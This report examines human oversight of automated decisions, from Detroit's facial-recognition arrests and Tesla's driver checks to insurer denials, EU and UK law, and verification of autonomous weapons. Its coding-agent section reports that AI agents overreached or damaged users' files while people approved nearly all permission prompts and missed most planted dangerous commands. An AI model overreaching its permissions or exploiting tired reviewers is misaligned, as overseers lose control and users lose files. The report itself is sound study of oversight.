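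Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a new set of rules. Its police now need independent evidence to arrest someone identified by a facial recognition match, even if a witness also picked that person from a line-up that followed directly from the match. These are still written rules, not technical constraints, but a federal court can enforce them for four years, so the police chief can't quietly relax them like an ordinary departmental policy.

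### Driver-attention checks

Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance by themselves but still require the driver to watch the road, which puts the driver on the loop. Carmakers check the driver's attention with sensors in the steering wheel or a camera pointed at the driver's face. If the driver seems inattentive, the car warns them and may eventually turn off the automated driving features.

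In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 partial driving automation systems and judged 11 poor. That April the US road safety regulator closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot. The regulator had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role, and concluded that the car's checks on driver attention were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do.

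Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, using a software update to add warnings. The regulator opened a new inquiry into whether this was enough. It noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Some of the stronger check that the government had in effect required was therefore an optional setting.

Tesla has since relaxed the checks on its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. In 2024 it stopped asking drivers to keep light force on the wheel when the cabin camera showed they were watching the road. This may have been an improvement, because a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of attention. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. That change is harder to defend, since nearly every US state bans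 texting while driving.

One argument for fewer warnings is that drivers who find them annoying may switch the system off and text anyway, with nothing steering the car. But this argument depends on the software being safe while nobody is watching, and the manufacturer still tells drivers they must supervise it. The company that sells the feature also decides how much supervision to enforce, and it can change that overnight in every car it has sold.

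### Approval prompts in coding agents

The best measurements of how people approve a machine's actions come from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, many used to stop and ask permission before taking an action that might do damage. Developers could approve each action, approve a whole category in advance or turn the prompts off.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 percent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval,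 which suggests that people think harder about one important question than about many minor ones.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers to do coding tasks, to find out whether users would notice real danger. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

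| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

If the company had required both checks to approve each command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. Adding a human reviewer to the software would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, a lower rate than they had overall.

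Testers got worse at catching dangerous commands as they reviewed more prompts. They rejected about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest measurement available of how a long run of routine approvals weakens later review.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless developers are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted everything. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands its automated check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocks everything would score 100 percent. Its comparison of real sessions is weaker still, because users chose their own mode and the sample included only sessions that a safety system had already flagged. But independent research also finds that people approve too readily. *From Delegation to Action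 Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others.

People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in, which may be sensible when a mistake is easy to undo.

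*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had enabled automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A person can read a short command carefully and still not know that it will start a program that deletes a folder.

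Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants had written beforehand blocked less overreach than approving each action or having another model review it. Wood and Carey propose that people set limits in advance for weapons, and this result counts against relying on such limits alone, although ordinary users writing rules for an office assistant have far less training than a commander planning an attack. The experiment also gives little support to approving each action, because people who were asked during the day explicitly approved most of the overreach.

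Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the check to most of its apps. Users can still approve each action themselves, and the company recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes. As with Patriot, the software offered both modes before the change, and most people will now use whichever is the default.

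### European and British law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to decide on welfare benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or override its output, and stop it. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Australian aged-care tool, which assessors could not override, would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

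The act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may take action on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This could have helped Williams if the second person had compared the images without knowing the first person's answer. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities, the bodies most likely to arrest or detain someone because of a match, where legislators consider the two-person check disproportionate.

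None of these duties applied in early December 2026. They were due to take effect in August, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Supporters of the delay argued that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. That is a fair practical objection, but the delay means the oversight requirements will not be legally binding until at least 16 months after they were due.

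Even when the duties apply, they won't cover weapons, because the act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. A welfare office will have to guard against automation bias when its software flags an overpayment, but the act will require nothing of an army that uses software to identify a house as a possible target.

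For civilian decisions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on the result. In December 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final decision.

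Britain inherited the same rule and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations used to be able to make a significant decision entirely by computer only if a contract required it, the person explicitly consented or the law authorised it. Since February 2026 they can usually do so without meeting any of these conditions, and the stricter limits apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

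The British act also clarifies that a decision counts as automated unless a person has "meaningful" involvement in it, so a batch signature like Cigna's would probably not qualify as human review. But for most decisions, the act moves that review from before the decision to after it and limits it to people who ask. Perhaps few will, since Cigna expected only 5 percent of its patients to appeal. PBS News Hour reported that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of more than 49 million denials across US insurance in 2021.

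### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Some critics think requiring human review can do harm. Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by computers, some required that a person be able to override the software, and others required that the person's involvement be meaningful. Green argued that all of them assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, but the evidence suggests people mostly can't.

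If that is right, the policies give false assurance. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because a person will check its output, and the public may accept it for the same reason. When something goes wrong, the caseworker who approved the result is blamed, while the officials who bought the system and the company that built it escape scrutiny. Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, the agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification.

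Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human reviewer may be there not only to catch errors but also to explain a decision, treat someone with dignity, slow a process down or take responsibility. A benefits officer who rarely changes the outcome can still listen to someone and tell them why they lost their payment. They agree with Green, though, that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what the person is for. Their defence of human review is also weaker for targeting, because the people under attack never meet the reviewer.

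Johann Laux gives a more practical reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and argues that institutions should be designed on that assumption, for example by having others supervise the overseers. Despite their differences, Laux and Green both want someone to check whether human oversight works.

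Green's claim about what people can do is too broad. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice when they could check it against a picture, and Australia's compliance officers could find out what someone had actually earned. But even if some reviewers succeed, the point about legitimacy holds as long as officials promise review without testing it. Cigna's signatures and the capital letters on the Detroit report show that such a promise can guarantee very little.

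Anthropic tested its reviewers by planting errors, the kind of evidence Green asks for, and relied on the reviewers less as a result. Anyone who demands evidence that human review works has to accept that the evidence may sometimes show the machine does better.

### How far the comparison with weapons goes

A person who has approved fifty harmless software commands is worse at spotting a dangerous one, and an officer who has approved fifty correct target nominations is almost certainly worse at spotting a mistaken one.

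Cigna wouldn't spend a few hundred dollars to examine a denial worth $135, and an Israeli officer thought a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time. In both cases the organisation weighed the resources a review would take against what the decision was worth to itself, and left out most of the harm to the person affected. Cheaper software makes this worse, because it lets an organisation pursue cases it once ignored as not worth the effort.

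Blame also tends to fall on the last person involved. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator takes the blame and protects the rest of the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Examples include the driver who looks away from the road and the Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand. This protection gives organisations a reason to keep a reviewer even when the review does nothing.

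The comparison with autonomous weapons fails after the decision is made, because people can appeal civilian decisions. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna had refused to cover, appealed and lost, then went to an outside reviewer and won seven months after the test. Few people appeal, but those who do can reveal a fault that affects thousands of others. A person on a target list receives no notice and can't send in documents to show that the software has confused them with someone else.

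Money can also be repaid, and most people wrongly charged a debt are alive to be compensated, unlike most victims of mistaken strikes. In 2026 the Australian government prepared laws to exempt compensation for about 125,000 Robodebt victims from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. But compensation doesn't undo all the harm, and the royal commission's report mentions press coverage of a young man's suicide.

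Courts and inquiries have forced civilian organisations to hand over documents and sometimes to change their rules. Williams obtained an enforceable limit on arrests, and the royal commission published the advice that Australian officials had ignored. Victims of US air strikes abroad can rarely sue the armed forces successfully, and the armed forces can keep evidence secret, as with the inquiry into the Minab school strike.

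Urgency justifies less review for a ship's missile defences than for an insurance claim, but a planned strike on a building calls for more review than the claim does. British law can let a computer decide first and a person reconsider later because the decision can usually be changed. A strike cannot be undone, so review can protect the people in the building only if it happens beforehand.

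## Checking from outside whether a weapon needs approval

The journalists, judges and commissioners who exposed civilian reviews that were only a formality worked from internal records. A treaty organisation or parliament that wants to know whether a weapon needs human approval may have only the weapon to examine, or its remains after an attack.

### Why inspecting the weapon rarely settles it

The Soviet Union's SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but a 1987 treaty with the United States banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this case to show that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check. They argue that AI systems have no equivalent, because researchers can't yet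 examine a neural network and agree on what harm it might do.

An inspector of an attack drone may not see the software that the crew will use. The designation drone, whose operator marks each target, may differ from the search drone, which finds its own, only in a file or a setting. Even if the inspector examines every file and finds no search function, the crew can load one the next day. Inspection works better when the weapon lacks a part it would need to find targets itself, such as an onboard computer.

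The most detailed proposal for getting around this problem is *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), which Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton, and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. They note that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify, because most of them have no room for a crew. A treaty that allowed remotely piloted weapons but banned autonomous ones would be much harder to check. Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous option, and expected states to reject the attempt as too intrusive.

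They hoped that testing would expose cheaters, since powerful autonomous weapons would need long trials that are hard to hide. That may still be true of a swarm built to attack warships, but it is less true of small drones. Ukraine reportedly held a trial of ten autonomous quadcopters in 2024, and the public learned of it two years later because a manufacturer disclosed it.

### A sealed record of each attack

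Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks as well as weapons. Whenever an operator ordered an attack, the control console would save what was on the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands it received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The two people might carry those codes in physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. The state would keep the whole record.

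A device at the console would then seal the record. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study. The box would calculate a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file. If someone changes a single bit of the file, the hash no longer matches. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The box would store the hash with the time of the command. Inspectors from the treaty organisation would visit periodically to copy these entries and check that the boxes were working and properly installed.

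Cryptographers call this a commitment. If *r* is the record and *H* is the hash function, the inspectors hold *h* = *H*(*r*) but can't read *r*. If there were good evidence that an attack had been autonomous, the organisation would ask the state for the record. The state would hand over a file *r′*, and the inspectors would check whether *H*(*r′*) = *h*. A match would mean that nobody had altered the file since the box sealed it. The state could reveal only some details if each part of the record had a separate hash.

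A second glass box, on the weapon, would detect each shot, record its time, and receive the console's hash by radio. If the console's time stamp was later than the shot, the command could not have caused the shot. If the weapon's box contained the hash, the weapon had been in contact with that console.

### What the record proves

A matching record is good evidence that an order came from a registered console before the weapon fired. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove which person gave the order. The hash also can't show that the record was true, because an army could stage the video or have software press the button. Doing this for thousands of attacks would take many people, any of whom might reveal it, so the scheme would make cheating on that scale difficult but not impossible.

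Records can't prove that the operator thought about the target, but they can sometimes rule it out. An order given one second after the picture appeared would be as revealing as the speed of Cigna's batch denials. Investigators could also check whether the screen had shown enough information to justify an attack. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they can't. An officer who saw only a name and a score from targeting software wouldn't meet that requirement.

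The scheme suits large, reusable aircraft better than the small drones used in Ukraine. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box. Jamming may prevent the hash from reaching the drone, so a missing hash would not prove that the attack was autonomous. The console's record would survive, but a drone launched without a registered console would leave no record, and would be detected only if someone noticed an attack with no matching record.

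Inspecting every weapon would also take a lot of labor. Gubrud and Altmann want states to register every remotely operated weapon. If an army launched 5,000 drones a week and an inspector needed 15 minutes to check the box on each new one, the work would take 1,250 hours a week, or about 31 full-time inspectors. Checking the consoles and a sample of the drones would be more realistic.

A sealed record could also cover decisions made before launch. The mission chip that Blycha and colleagues proposed in 2026 would keep its own records. If an army sealed the approved area, time limit and target types before each flight, investigators could later compare them with where the drone went and what it hit. This would not need a radio link during the attack. The record would show the limits the commander had set, but not that anyone had approved the particular target.

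### The secrecy objection

Governments have good reasons to keep targeting software secret. An enemy who knows how a drone recognises a tank can disguise its tanks to avoid detection. On the last evening of the expert talks in Geneva in September 2026, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, according to a United Nations transcript.

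Sealed records largely avoid this problem because inspectors never see the weapon's code and see attack data only in a dispute. The inspectors' database would still contain the time of every attack, so an enemy who stole it could work out when and how often an army strikes. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore a little too optimistic when they argue that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish". Inspectors could reduce the damage from a theft by collecting the entries months after the attacks.

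Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when an inquiry asks for the record itself. A state with a lot to hide could refuse to hand it over or say it had lost it. A treaty would need a rule that a missing record counts against the state, and the 2013 sketch doesn't include one. The US Department of Defense's handling of the Minab findings suggests how reluctant an armed force can be to release such findings, even after officials have acknowledged a mistake.

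A parliament has an advantage here because it can send its own members or auditors with security clearances. The US Senate's draft would require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and such auditors could examine them. But the department could edit the records first unless someone outside it held the hashes.

### Reviews, reports, tests and wreckage

Other checks are easier to introduce but reveal less.

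| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| National weapons review | Whether government lawyers think the weapon and its planned use are lawful | A mode that crews turn on after the review |
| Incident reports | Failures that someone noticed and reported | An unapproved attack that hit what the army wanted to hit |
| Test access | Whether a weapon attacks when nobody approves | Software that the owner removed before the test |
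| Study of wreckage | Parts, and sometimes code | The mode in use, if the weapon had several |

Weapons reviews have the firmest legal basis. Parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must examine whether a new weapon would break international law. But each government reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results to itself. Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, insisted in September that states conduct reviews only according to their own obligations.

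Tests are probably the most useful of the four. Inspectors could cut a drone's radio link, withhold approval and put a dummy tank in front of it. If the drone attacks, it doesn't need approval. If it waits, the inspectors have learned only about that drone with that software. Random sampling would tell them more about the other drones. If an army has secretly altered 5 percent of its drones and inspectors test 50 drones at random, the chance of missing every altered one is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. But the tests must be unannounced, because an army with warning could reload the approved software before the visit.

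Investigators can examine a weapon's wreckage even when its owner refuses to cooperate. In Zaporizhzhia, they learned a lot from a drone's memory because Russia had not encrypted it, but future manufacturers can easily encrypt theirs.

Some treaties work without any of these checks. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no verification measures, and that a private monitoring group does much of the checking for the landmine and cluster munition treaties. But an army that gives up blinding lasers loses little, while one that gives up autonomous drones might lose battles to an enemy that kept them.

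In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann recommend verifying a ban by combining attack records with routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases, and with national intelligence. They expected this to deter cheating because the military benefits were "uncertain and hypothetical". Those benefits have since become more tangible. Fujimoto and Benz, however, suggest it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

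### What the expert group agreed

States have been working on the rules that such checks would enforce. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted them by consensus on September 5, 2026. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the text as non-binding.

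The group argued at length over whether the definition should depend on what a weapon can do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the previous December, covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Israel and Greece wanted to drop "can", while Britain, Canada and others wanted to keep it. On the last evening the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded the understanding that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended.

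This test is stricter than the one in Directive 3000.09, which depends on what the department intends. A drone with an unused search mode would seem to meet the new definition. But the group kept the earlier draft's exception for cases in which people have determined the specific target or group, and the chair confirmed that a class of targets doesn't count as a group. The rules would probably cover a two-mode drone except when a person had picked its target, so an inspector couldn't tell from the drone alone whether they applied to a given attack.

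The chair changed the wording on the human role from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United States welcomed the change. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September 1 debate, the US delegate said the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that automated controls had carried out human judgments for decades. Pakistan objected that the new order could be read to mean that a machine might control itself.

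Negotiators weakened other parts of the text in the final days. The chair deleted a paragraph that Austria said had covered manufacturing, among other matters. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others. Of these losses, traceability matters most for verification, because a state with no duty to keep records may have none to seal.

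### Whether the text requires anything of the weapon

The chair had proposed letting people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from an attack's expected effects that it will comply with the law of war. Pakistan warned that a commander could meet this condition with a good-faith judgment, whatever the weapon then did. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. An army can meet a standard of conduct through orders and training, but engineers have to build the capacity into the weapon.

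Ireland and Norway proposed wording that would have required this capacity. Norway's version would have required that people be able to apply their judgments to the weapon while it operated, including when changing circumstances called for a new assessment. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which was impossible for air defences with only seconds to respond. Norway answered that it meant only that someone must be able to act on a judgment whenever the law requires one. That requirement could still rule out a long search flight without a radio link over an area where civilians might arrive.

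The United States and Israel opposed even the chair's milder condition because they believed existing law doesn't require a specific finding of compliance before each use. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain said some measures of control govern people and others govern weapons, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. On that reading, a state could choose between a policy and a technical constraint.

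The draft did contain some measures that engineers would have to build in. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, lists the ability to deactivate the weapon and assurances that only a human can change its targets and mission limits, but neither is an approval step. The rule on changes would stop the software from widening its own mission, but an officer could still switch the drone from designation to search.

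Norway and several others also wanted to limit how many engagements a weapon may carry out before someone authorises it again. The chair proposed deleting this limit because the draft already mentioned the scale of an operation. A limit of one would come close to requiring approval of each attack by a sentry gun, but it would change nothing for a drone that can explode only once.

In den Bosch later summarised the adopted text for a preparatory meeting, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's mentions a capacity to intervene. Turkey declared before the adoption that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. A written policy would therefore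 probably be enough for a government to comply, even if the policy let a weapon choose its own targets within limits set before launch.

Most supporters of a treaty don't demand approval of each attack either. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, told the group that meaningful human control does not mean constant direct control. The Red Cross said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. Gubrud and Altmann designed their records for a stricter rule, under which a person decides on every use of force.

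The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, unlike a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon. These limits would make mistakes less likely even without an approval step. However, they would be no easier to verify than an approval requirement, since the list of permitted targets is also a file.

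### The October vote and the November conference

In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews reported that the Red Cross counted 163 states supporting the call. The Assembly's resolution a year earlier had asked states to complete the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly). Such resolutions aren't binding. The weapons convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states don't belong to it.

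The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and any one of them could block it because the convention works by consensus.

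Russia would leave the most to national policy. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate called human control an important part of complying with the law of war, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules.

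The compromise gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work on an instrument, and the group is due to recommend its legal form in 2028. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, the conference's Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement that kept a binding treaty possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating a treaty immediately.

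Supporters could also take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a single country can't block them. Anews says the campaign coalition had identified this option before the conference. A treaty written there could require attack records and inspections that Russia or the United States would not accept, but only the states that joined would have to let inspectors in.
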